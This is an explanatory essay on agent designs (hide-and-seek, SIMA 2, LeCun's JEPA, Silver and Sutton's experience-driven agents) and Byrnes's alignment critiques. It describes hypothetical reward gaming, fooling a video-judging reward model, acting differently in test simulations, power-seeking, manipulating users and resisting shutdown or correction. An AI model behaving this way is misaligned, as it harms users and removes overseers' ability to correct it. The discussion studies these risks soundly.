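| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building the shelter |

Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end once the hiders locked the ramps. Box surfing was possible because the simulation, through an oversight, let an agent apply a moving force to itself even when it was not touching the ground. An agent that stood on a box and held on to it could therefore move the box too. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted chasing and fort-building but not box surfing. The technology site Packt Hub lists other exploits that OpenAI found. Hiders used flaws in the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the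 right angle. Before the designers added a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders sometimes took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

The agents learned something about each other. A hider's reward depended on what seekers could see, so it had to keep walls and boxes between itself and them. Hiders also learned to divide the work, and teams of three locked 36% more boxes in the preparation phase than a hider working alone.

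Yet none of the six strategies depends on what the other side believes. A locked shelter keeps seekers out whether or not they know where the hiders are. A feint, in which a hider lets itself be seen going one way and then doubles back, would depend on the seeker's belief, but no such stage emerged. The timing also suggests that the agents did little to anticipate each other. A hider that could work out what a seeker might do with a ramp would have locked the ramps away in advance, but these hiders learned to lock them away only after about 10 million episodes in which seekers were learning to use them.

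The skills did not carry over well to new tasks either. Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five tests in the same kind of arena and compared them with agents that started from scratch or had practised only exploring. Hide-and-seek training helped in three tests. In a test of building a shelter around an object, which should have suited agents that had learned to hide, the trained agents learned slightly more slowly than those that started from scratch. Competition of this kind can teach agents effective tactics against each other while they know very little about minds. The result may depend on the game, however, because physical barriers worked so well that the agents didn't need deception, which a game such as poker would reward directly.

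### SIMA 2: a language model learns to act

The SIMA Team (2025) built SIMA 2, an agent that plays 3D video games from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. Its core is Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's language model. SIMA 2 writes its key presses and mouse movements as text in a fixed format, which a program converts into actions. It can also write private reasoning and talk to the user. When a user tells it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it reasons that this means the red one and walks there.

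Before any training in games, Gemini was almost the reverse of AdA, in that it could explain what a campfire is for but could rarely walk to one. Across ten of the environments later used for training, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, even after considerable work on their prompts. The SIMA Team concluded that skill at acting in a world does not emerge from pre-training on language and images, and that developers have to train it separately.

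The team did so mainly with recordings of people playing. In some recordings, one person played while following live instructions from another, so each instruction came before the actions it caused. Recordings of play contain no reasoning, so the team used Gemini Pro to add reasoning and dialogue to a smaller set of them. The team then trained SIMA 2 by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check, most of them suggested by contractors who had explored the games. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players, although it remained weak at combat and gathering resources.

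The team also tested SIMA 2 in games that were not part of this training. In Minecraft, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in two. In the Viking survival game ASKA, it could do things SIMA 1 could not, such as finding a campfire. On their first attempt, people new to these games completed about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team considers the agent's initial ability close to that of these beginners, but warns against comparing the scores directly. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often explored badly. In *The Gunk*, a story-driven game with an unfamiliar suction tool, SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions throughout.

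### The self-improvement loop

Up to this point people had supplied most of what SIMA 2 learned from. In the next experiments, other Gemini models took over their work:

1. One Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the current state of the game and gives SIMA 2 an instruction it can probably carry out.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model, the reward model, watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100. It considers whether SIMA 2 completed the task and whether it wasted effort. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
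4. SIMA 2 trains on its scored attempts, and the task setter can use the results to choose practice for its weaker skills.

People still influenced the scores somewhat, because the team adjusted the reward model's instructions until its scores matched human preferences on a small set of recordings.

In ASKA, the team first ran the loop on a fixed list of tasks. At first SIMA 2 succeeded at less than a quarter of them. After several rounds it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. The same reward model produced both the training signal and these scores, so some of the gain could come from learning what that model scores highly. A second test is better evidence. After SIMA 2 had trained with the full loop, in which the task setter chose the tasks, people instructed it to work through ASKA's sequence of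 tools and buildings. It got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

The team also ran the loop in worlds generated by Genie 3, a world model that creates an environment from a text description or an opening image and then produces each new frame in response to the player's controls. According to *Genie 3*, a NeurIPS keynote abstract, the model runs at 24 frames per second and keeps its worlds consistent for several minutes. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

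AdA's reward came from an exact condition on the state of the world, which an agent can satisfy only by changing that world. In this loop, SIMA 2's reward came from a language model that judged video of the attempt, so an agent can earn reward by making a failed attempt look successful. The SIMA Team reports no such behaviour, but an agent that understood how a language model judges videos would be better able to try it, and SIMA 2 starts from the same family of models as its judge.

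### Which came first in SIMA 2?

Gemini learned about people, AI systems and AI training from text before it could act competently in a 3D world, so SIMA 2 follows the knowledge-first order. The SIMA Team did not test it on false beliefs or on knowledge of its own training, so this conclusion rests on what language models generally know and on how much of Gemini's ability SIMA 2 kept. SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original model in coding, 15% lower in mathematics and 20% lower in science, in relative terms. It also seems to have kept some social knowledge, since it can ask what a user means when a request is ambiguous and, according to Google DeepMind (2025), can describe what it intends to do.

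Later training could erase such knowledge. The SIMA Team cites findings that training a model only on actions can destroy its ability to hold a conversation, and it mixed ordinary Gemini training data with the gameplay to prevent this. An agent that learned from its own experience for years without that mixture might forget much of what it had read about people. Developers have a strong reason to avoid this, because SIMA 2 relies heavily on its general knowledge to cope with unfamiliar games.

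SIMA 2 is a small-scale borderline case between language models and their successors, because it learned new skills in ASKA without human demonstrations from that game. An open-ended learner like this can keep improving as long as its developers supply new worlds, without passing through an agent-first stage.

### Generated worlds in 2026

Work in 2026 has extended both the supply of worlds and the agents that train in them. *Agent-World* (2026) applies this approach to office-like work with software tools. Its system builds practice environments from real databases, generates tasks whose results a program can check, and trains agents on them by reinforcement learning. It then looks for the agents' weaknesses and creates more tasks to address them. The agents outperformed strong earlier systems across 23 benchmarks, and a greater variety of environments improved their performance further.

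*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) proposes that a general agent should first improve inside a world model that is cheap to run, which would also serve as a safety check before the agent acts in the real world. Data from its real actions would then improve both the agent and the model, as in Dyna. Waymo already uses a version of Genie 3 to simulate rare situations for its robotaxis, according to the encyclopedia article *Genie (world model)*. This kind of safety check is more reliable for an agent like AdA, which has no concept of a test. An agent built around a language model may know that developers test AI in simulations, and could behave differently if it recognised that it was in one.

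*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version of Genie on 27 October, with sound, more natural human movement and steering by Gemini models. In one robotics example, Gemini 4 Argon writes a multi-step plan and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation runs. Two weeks later, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented a new model for controlling real robots. Like SIMA 2, it is a vision-language-action model, a type that usually starts from a network trained on text and images.

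Developers could also place an agent with no language model in Genie's worlds, where it would meet simulated people. Characters in Genie 4 move naturally and can speak. But Google DeepMind lists complex interactions among several independent agents as an unsolved problem on its *Genie 4* page, and a simulation lasts only a few minutes. If a character forgets what it saw, or its behaviour does not depend on what it knows, a learner has no reason to track that character's beliefs. An agent trained from scratch in such worlds might become good at moving among people well before it understood them. Google DeepMind instead names agents like SIMA, which start with a language model, as the ones that could learn new skills there.

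## LeCun's proposal: a world model first, with built-in costs

AdA needed centuries of simulated play, and SIMA 2 needed a language model to start from. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent about 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, wants agents that need neither. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sketches an agent that first learns how the world works, mostly by watching it, and then uses what it has learned to plan. LeCun compares it to a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. The teenager already expects a car to skid if it takes a bend too fast, while a reinforcement learning system may have to skid thousands of times to learn this.

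### The modules

The design has six modules. The examples in the table imagine a robot that carries a cup of tea across a room.

| Module | What it does | In the tea robot |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the present situation from sensor data | Locates the cup, the table and a person standing between them |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts the results of possible actions | Predicts where the cup and the person will be in a few seconds |
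| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted situations with their costs | Keeps a record of a chair now hidden behind the person |
| Cost | Gives each situation a number for how bad it is | Counts distance from the table and closeness to the person |
| Actor | Proposes actions, improves them and sends the first one to the motors | Tries out the direct route and a detour |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to the task | Makes delivering the tea the current subgoal |

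The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, and its designers fix it in advance so that learning can't change it. For a robot, LeCun suggests costs for a low battery, dangerous heat and too much force on the body. He also suggests drives such as curiosity, and social costs that make human company and praise pleasant and human pain unpleasant. The critic is trainable and predicts future intrinsic costs, much as a value function predicts future reward. It learns by retrieving a past situation from memory along with the intrinsic cost that followed. The total is a weighted sum:

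C(s) = u₁·IC₁(s) + u₂·IC₂(s) + … + v₁·TC₁(s) + v₂·TC₂(s) + …

Here, s is a situation, the IC terms are intrinsic costs, the TC terms come from the critic, and the configurator sets the weights u and v. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the design and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals.

### Choosing an action by its predicted cost

The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the situations that would follow, and the cost module adds up their costs. The actor then changes the sequence to lower the total. Suppose the tea robot's cost at each step is the remaining distance to the table in metres, plus 10 if it passes too close to the person. Over four steps, the direct route costs 2 + (1 + 10) + 0 + 0 = 13 and the detour costs 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 5. The robot takes the first step of the detour, looks again and makes a new plan.

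This kind of planning is slow, and it occupies the agent's only world model. LeCun therefore wants the agent to train a fast policy to copy the plans it finds, so that familiar tasks no longer require search.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives reward from the environment after it acts, and has no access to the rule that determines the reward. The tea robot would have to bump into people to learn that collisions are bad. LeCun's agent contains the rule, so it can apply it to a collision it has only predicted. Its modules are also differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in any action would change the total cost, and use this to improve a plan without trying every alternative.

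LeCun considers this closer to optimal control, a branch of engineering, than to reinforcement learning. Steven Byrnes classes it as model-based reinforcement learning, and the design does differ only modestly from DreamerV3, which also scores imagined futures. The bigger difference is that LeCun expects most of the agent's learning to come from predicting observations, with reward in a minor role. The design is a successor to language models in that it doesn't depend on text, but much of its competence would come from watching recordings rather than from reward or its own actions.

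### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess at every leaf on a tree. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One encoder turns the earlier part of a video, x, into a set of numbers s(x), and another turns the later part, y, into s(y). A predictor then tries to get from one to the other, and training reduces its error:

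E = D(s(y), Pred(s(x), z))

D measures the distance between the real representation and the predicted one. The extra variable z represents what can't be predicted from the past. If a car approaches a fork in the road, z might be 0 for the left branch and 1 for the right. The encoder can drop the texture of the pavement, because the model doesn't have to reconstruct it.

This freedom can lead to what researchers call collapse. If both encoders output the same numbers for every video, the prediction is always perfect and the model has learned nothing. To prevent this, LeCun proposes that training also favour representations that carry a lot of information. One method, VICReg, requires each number to vary from example to example and penalises numbers that duplicate each other. The designers must also limit how much information z can hold, or z could supply the answer itself.

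Unlike MuZero's world model, a JEPA keeps whatever it can predict, whether or not it affects reward. LeCun would also stack several JEPAs, with the lower levels predicting the next few seconds in detail and the higher ones further ahead in outline. For a commute, the top level might plan a drive to the station and then a train ride, and pass each stage down as a subgoal.

### V-JEPA 2: from watching video to moving a robot arm

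The fullest test of these ideas so far comes from LeCun's former group at Meta. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the model predict the representations of the missing parts. To prevent collapse, they took the target representations from a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

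The training so far had covered a lot of movement but not the effects of the model's own actions. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. The recordings included failed attempts, and the training used no rewards or task labels. V-JEPA 2-AC takes the current image, the arm's position and a movement, and predicts the representation of the next image.

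A person sets the task by supplying a picture of the desired result. The system samples 800 possible movements, predicts a representation of the result of each, and measures how far it is from the representation of the goal picture. It then samples again around the best candidates, for ten rounds in all. The arm makes the best movement found, of at most about 13 centimetres, and the process starts again.

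Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained on more than a million robot recordings and then trained to imitate the full dataset from which the 62 hours came. The table shows success rates over ten attempts per task in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
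| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65 | 10 |

They also tried Cosmos, a world model that generates video, in one of the laboratories. It took four minutes to choose each movement and never managed to pick up an object and place it. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many candidates. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites later work that attributes JEPA's success at planning to learning the effects of actions and predicting representations instead of pixels.

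These results support LeCun's claim that watching can replace a lot of practice, but they are weak evidence of goal pursuit. In the timed comparison with Cosmos, the system planned only one movement ahead. For the pick-and-place tasks, people also supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, and the system switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. As the system predicts further ahead, errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. It is also sensitive to the camera's position, and the researchers tried several positions before finding one that worked.

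V-JEPA 2-AC doesn't test LeCun's cost module either. It has no intrinsic cost or critic, and it minimises only the distance to a goal image that a person chose.

### New results and AMI Labs

*JEPA-ICL* (2026) describes a robot policy that follows a video of a person doing a task to do the task itself. After training on 15 tasks, it succeeded in 80% of attempts at them, 12 percentage points more than the next best method, but it needed ten robot demonstrations for each new task. *H-JEPA* (2026) addresses hierarchical world models, which LeCun left as an open problem, and *JEPA Dots* (2026) uses language to guide a robot's world model. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported the JEPA approach to training but found that current models were still brittle.

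LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. Fortune (2025) reported that he is its executive chairman and chose Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the health-technology company Nabla, as chief executive. In March 2026 AMI raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia and Samsung, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

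The company's plans follow the 2022 paper closely. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) describes world models that learn abstract representations of sensor data and ignore unpredictable details. The Singapore Economic Development Board quotes a company statement that these systems will plan sequences of actions "with an emphasis on safety and reliability", but AMI has disclosed little about how they will do this. In September, Michael Rabbat, one of the researchers behind V-JEPA 2 and now AMI's vice-president of world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" (ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), summarising TechCrunch). The encyclopedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* puts a saleable product about five years away.

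LeCun was still calling language models a dead end in July, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Part of his original case has not held up. In his 2022 paper, he considered it essentially impossible to give such a model a new goal as it runs, yet four Gemini agents have since beaten Minecraft on a single instruction. His argument that text leaves out much of what people know about the physical world is stronger, and Gemini's poor play before its SIMA 2 training supports it.

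### What such an agent would know about people and itself

LeCun's design puts physical knowledge before action, but that alone doesn't make it knowledge-first. He expects social knowledge to come later, as he thinks it does in infants, who learn about objects, then about cause and effect, and then build on both to understand language and other people.

V-JEPA 2 learned something about people from internet video before it controlled a robot arm. Assran and colleagues tested this with recordings of people cooking, filmed from the cook's point of view. They trained a small network on top of V-JEPA 2's representations to predict the action that would begin one second later. Its five best guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action, compared with 27.6% for the previous best system, which used a language model. Larger versions of V-JEPA 2 did better than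 smaller ones.

Predicting that someone at a dirty sink will wash it doesn't require any idea of what the person believes. Accuracy also fell for actions further in the future. Still, an agent with this training would start with far more knowledge of human behaviour than AdA had.

LeCun proposes a separate "ego model" to predict how the agent's own body will respond to commands, and adds that it could serve as a template for modelling other agents. It would contain nothing about the agent's training or the people who oversee it. A language model can pick up such facts from text about AI, but V-JEPA 2 learned from images without language, so it would have learned little from what was said in a recorded lecture on machine learning. An agent of this kind could become competent and somewhat familiar with people while having almost no situational awareness.

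Developers may not leave it in that state for long. Assran and colleagues also connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model so it could answer questions about videos, and they describe language as a more natural way than pictures to set goals. AMI's first partner is Nabla, whose software turns doctors' conversations with patients into medical notes.

### Guardrail costs and Byrnes's reply

LeCun believes his design would make AI controllable. The slides for his Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), describe systems that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". The safety would come from the intrinsic cost, which could include guardrails. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives violating hard-coded behavioural constraints as an example of such a cost. Since the agent acts only to reduce its total cost, and learning can't alter the intrinsic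 part, the agent would count any guardrail violation against a plan before carrying it out.

This works best for things that are easy to measure, such as the force of a robot's grip, but even then the weights matter. If the configurator cut the tea robot's penalty for passing too close to a person from 10 to 1, the direct route would cost 4 and the detour 5, and the robot would brush past the person. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make guardrails hard to control, but in this example changing one weight is enough to make the guardrail fail. A guardrail also depends on the world model. A cost for upsetting people can't rule out a plan if the agent fails to predict that the plan will upset them, so an agent with little social knowledge would break the guardrail without intending to.

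*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable agent care about people or stay under their control. Some of LeCun's suggestions would encourage the opposite behavior. If an agent has a cost for a low battery and can predict that people might not recharge it, it will predict a lower cost for plans that secure its own power supply, such as sweet-talking its owners or reaching a socket without permission. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives. Leaving these drives out would not solve the problem, because an agent may need curiosity to learn, and even a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell is easier to reach with more power and resources.

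The social costs are meant to counteract this, but LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes has to guess how they would work. In his version, people rate video frames for joy, praise and pain, a network learns to predict the ratings, and the designers freeze it and install it as a cost. The agent might then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thank it. Byrnes uses this example to illustrate a wider problem. An agent that searches for plans with low predicted cost is also searching for mistakes in the frozen network and in the critic's estimates of unfamiliar situations, and it will find more of them as it gets better at searching.

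One commenter objected that LeCun's cost module takes the world model's representations as input, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might reduce the errors but would make the examples harder for people to label. Using representations also creates a new problem, because a fixed cost module would have to work with representations that change as the agent learns. V-JEPA 2-AC avoids this by freezing its encoder, but an agent that had to keep learning about the world could not keep its encoder frozen indefinitely.

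Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, because people are sometimes kind and something in the brain must make them so. But he wants researchers to find it before they finish the rest of the design. Otherwise they could know how to build capable agents that are indifferent to people without knowing how to build friendly ones.

LeCun does not seem to have answered this directly. A forum post, *LeCun says making a utility function is intractable*, complains that he has not responded to any criticism of the plan, including Byrnes's. He has said on Twitter that alignment will be manageable, and that discussing it is speculation until someone has a design for human-level AI. He has also argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. That may be true, but Byrnes's argument doesn't assume such a drive, since the agent he describes seeks control only to keep its battery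 charged.

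## Silver and Sutton's agents that learn from experience

LeCun gives reward a minor role and expects an agent to learn mostly by watching. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who designed Dyna, treat reward as central. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by acting in the world and learning from the results. They expect the data from this experience to far exceed the human data used to train language models. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, that aims to use no human data.

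### Why human data would set a ceiling

Text records what people already know, so a network that only imitates it is unlikely to find a theorem or a drug that nobody has discovered. The supply is also limited, and Silver and Sutton think developers have used up most of the data that could improve a strong model, or soon will.

Human judgement can also limit what an AI learns. Suppose a cook scores an AI's cake recipes by reading them. If the cook wrongly believes that olive oil ruins a cake, the AI will learn to avoid olive oil. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, because the expert scores an action without seeing its consequences. If a person eats the cake and reports how it tasted, the feedback still comes from a human, but it is based on a consequence, so the AI can discover that the cook was wrong.

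An AI that imitates people may also inherit their mistaken ways of reasoning. An AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton argue that an AI must do the same.

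Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more with the help of a proof-checking system. AlphaProof is good evidence that experience can take a system beyond its human examples, but not that a system can do without them. The ceiling on what imitation can achieve also applies only to systems trained by imitation alone, and today's language models are no longer trained that way.

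### Longer streams, wider actions and plans without words

A typical chatbot of early 2025 answered a question and kept little of it for the next conversation. Silver and Sutton want an agent to keep learning from a single stream of experience that lasts for years. A health agent might follow a user's sleep, exercise and diet for months and adjust its advice to the trends. It could also accept a short-term loss for a larger gain later.

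This requires a much longer horizon than that of DreamerV3, which gives a reward 17 seconds away about 37% of its full value. An agent that acts once a minute would need a discount factor of about 0.999977 to give a reward one month away the same weight. Such training would favour patience, which is useful for improving someone's health but also for deception.

Besides exchanging text with users, the agents could operate a computer through the same interface people use, run code, point a telescope or control a robot arm in a laboratory. Their rewards would be grounded, meaning they would come from measured effects on the world, such as exam results, energy use or the strength of a new material.

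The agents would not have to plan in human language either. Silver and Sutton expect them to find more efficient ways of thinking, and suggest a world model that predicts the consequences of each action, including the reward. A health agent choosing between recommending a gym and recommending a podcast could predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, and what the user would say next. To do this well, it would have to learn something about the user, so it would gain social knowledge as it became competent, while an agent that searches for stronger materials in a simulator would not need that knowledge.

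A plan covering months of experience would contain far too many single actions. Sutton's own design, OaK (Options and Knowledge), which he described in a 2025 talk, *The OaK Architecture*, would let an agent find larger steps for itself. The agent picks out a feature of its experience, such as standing in a doorway of the maze, and sets itself the subtask of reaching it. It learns an option, a way of behaving that achieves the subtask and then stops. It also learns a model of where the option will leave it and how much reward it will collect on the way. It can then plan in steps from one doorway to the next instead of one square at a time.

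In OaK this cycle continues for as long as the agent runs. Dreamer 4 got its sequence of subgoals from its designers, and LeCun did not specify how his configurator would find subgoals, so OaK addresses a gap in both designs. But Sutton presented OaK as a vision, and it needs more reliable continual learning methods than researchers have.

### A reward that users can correct

A single measured signal makes a poor goal for an assistant, because users want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore propose that a neural network should produce the reward. The network receives the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and selects or combines measured signals to fit what the user has asked for. The reward might be exam results for a user who wants help with Spanish, or depend on heart rate, sleep and steps for one who wants to improve their fitness.

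They give no formula, but the simplest version for the fitness request would be a weighted sum:

r = w₁·H + w₂·S + w₃·T

H, S and T are scores from 0 to 1 for resting heart rate (a lower rate scores higher), sleep and steps. Suppose the network starts with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Long walks late at night might score 0.6 for heart rate, 0.3 for sleep and 0.9 for steps, which gives a reward of 0.72. Shorter walks and an early bedtime might score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, which gives only 0.58, so the agent learns to recommend the late walks.

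After a week the user complains of exhaustion. This feedback changes the reward network, which now uses weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The late walks are worth 0.54 and the early bedtime 0.67, so the agent changes its advice. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels. At the lower level the agent maximises the current combination of measured signals, and at the upper level the system adjusts that combination to increase the user's satisfaction. A little human data can guide a lot of learning, because the sensors supply a signal all day and the user has to comment only now and then.

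Silver and Sutton also present the scheme as a safety measure. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth to make them. They argue that if users could correct the reward, signs of human concern would change the goal before that happened. Silver made a similar argument on a DeepMind podcast, which *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) quotes at length. Silver added that he did not claim to have the answers, and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research.

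Silver and Sutton acknowledge other risks in the 2025 paper. Agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. But they also expect the physical world to slow these agents down, since even a drug designed by AI must go through trials, which take time. That limit would not slow an agent that learns mainly in simulation.

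### Byrnes's objections to the fitness example

Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents, but he thinks this reward scheme would make them indifferent to people. He asks how an agent capable of anything would earn the most reward. It could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker and drug the user to sleep, or force the user to exercise forever and prevent anyone from switching the agent off. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish might copy itself, earn or steal money, and bribe the examiner. These are examples of specification gaming, in which an agent gets high reward in a way its designers did not want.

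In the weighted sum above, the shaker and the drug might score 0.2 for heart rate and 1 for both sleep and steps. The reward is then 0.84 both before and after the user's correction, well above the reward for either honest plan. A furious user could push the network to put all the weight on heart rate. The agent could then slip the user a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart.

Silver and Sutton describe their two-level scheme only briefly, so Byrnes has to guess at the details. He imagines "good" and "bad" buttons that train a small learning system, which sets the weights on perhaps 100 signals. His general argument against the scheme is that if a capable agent can exploit every possible set of weights, a clever method of choosing among them doesn't help. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that one could also treat the user's feedback as the overall reward. Byrnes replies that the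 agent could then gain by forcing or manipulating the user into giving good feedback.

Correction also takes time, because the agent chooses plans by its learned value function, which changes only after the agent sees the results. Most mistakes are harmless enough to correct afterwards, but if the plan is to copy itself elsewhere or rewrite its own reward function, the correction may come too late. An agent that can foresee correction may also plan to avoid it, and then the usual practice of switching an agent off, adjusting its reward and trying again would stop working.

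One remedy would be to reward only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. This would give the agent much less reason to seek power, but it would also prevent the months-long planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton see a benefit in effective strategies that people can't understand, while other DeepMind researchers, who developed a training method called MONA, try to avoid them. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting and thinks that real AGI probably needs long-term goals, so he sees a real conflict between reducing power-seeking and allowing long-term planning.

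His extreme examples assume an agent far more capable than a fitness app, so a weak agent might not behave this way. They still show that user feedback protects people only while those people can notice what the agent is doing and remain free to object.

### Replies in the discussion

A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that specification gaming would also hold back an AI's abilities. An AI that earns reward for research papers that look good will write impressive papers that are wrong, so developers might have to solve the problem before they could build anything very powerful.

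Byrnes answered with a simple reward button. The owner tells the AI to earn a billion dollars, waits until the money is in the bank, checks how the AI got it, and only then presses the button. This requires an agent that can learn from very rare rewards. He thinks nobody yet knows how to build one for complex, open-ended environments, but AGI would need that ability anyway. The AI could make its owner rich for as long as it couldn't seize the button. He conceded that the method would fail for alignment research, because the AI would be trying to convince the owner, and people often find wrong arguments convincing.

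The commenter replied that it would be a reason for optimism if an AI more capable than people went a year without seizing the button. Byrnes agreed, provided it could have seized the button and chose not to. He had been describing an AI that wanted the button but could not get it. After a year of good behaviour, developers could tell the two cases apart only if they knew what the AI was able to do.

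Another commenter objected that ordinary human feedback would fix the problem in the fitness examples, because an AI can't force people to approve of it while its values are still forming, and early attempts to do so would bring negative feedback. The commenter worried more that the AI would learn some odd stand-in for human approval, which would misguide it in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes compared the AI to AlphaZero, which may learn early on that losing its queen is bad but later finds positions where sacrificing it wins. An agent that keeps learning and exploring will similarly find strategies that early feedback discouraged.

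The comparison works only if the agent can try the strategy or predict that it will succeed. AlphaZero had an exact simulator and 44 million practice games. If a health agent has learned that coercion brings complaints, it would need a good model of people to work out when coercion would succeed. Early feedback may therefore restrain an agent longer if the agent is still learning how people react.

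A third commenter suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver might reply that the scheme is incomplete, but that developers will be able to improve it before AI can do catastrophic harm. Byrnes doubts that anyone should rely on this without knowing that the problem has a solution, although he thinks it probably does. Sutton has questioned the worry, noting in a talk that the AIs people fear "don't even exist yet". Byrnes answers that Sutton, in his own paper, reasons in detail about AIs that don't exist yet.

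### Where human data comes back in

Silver and Sutton's proposal still uses human data. AlphaProof began with human proofs, and the proposed reward scheme relies on feedback from users. They also say an agent could use a language model's computations to choose each action as it plans, or to simulate and judge the consequences. A reward network that can interpret "improve my fitness" also needs some command of language, and the obvious source is a model trained on text.

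An assistant built this way could therefore begin with most of what a language model knows about people and AI. Later experience might take it far beyond human knowledge in medicine or materials science, but it would still have known about people before it had long-term goals. It would be closer to SIMA 2 than to AdA. A learner could follow the agent-first order only if it lacked these sources at the start, and Ineffable Intelligence has chosen to build such a learner.

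### Ineffable Intelligence

According to Fortune (2026), Silver became a director of Ineffable Intelligence in January 2026, two months after the company was formed. In April, the London company announced $1.1 billion of seed funding at a valuation of $5.1 billion, including the new money. *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm, Cooley, gives its mission as building a "superlearner that discovers all knowledge from its own experience". The investment firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, then the largest seed investment in Europe. The British Business Bank, owned by the UK government, invested $20 million.

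Silver thinks researchers have largely solved the easier problem of building systems that know what people already know. The harder problem, he told NVIDIA, is to build systems that discover new knowledge. NVIDIA, an investor in Silver's company and its technical partner, describes training on simulation and on forms of experience "quite distinct from human language". Unlike a language model, which trains on a fixed collection of text, a superlearner produces its own data as it acts, observes, receives a score and updates, so the two companies are designing hardware and software to keep that loop running at very large scale. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Google Cloud would supply the infrastructure.

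Ineffable then hired six senior people whom it calls cofounders, Kahn (2026) reported in September in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind, InstaDeep*. Junhyuk Oh, who runs reinforcement learning there, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover reinforcement learning algorithms. Wojciech Czarnecki, who oversees the science team, worked at DeepMind on agents that learned to play capture the flag in teams. Both also worked on AlphaStar, which beat top human players at the strategy game StarCraft II.

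Silver's company has made news for its funding and hiring, but it has no known result that tests the idea. In *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, FutureSearch gives early 2028 as its median forecast for a first public result, which it expects to come from games or simulated environments.

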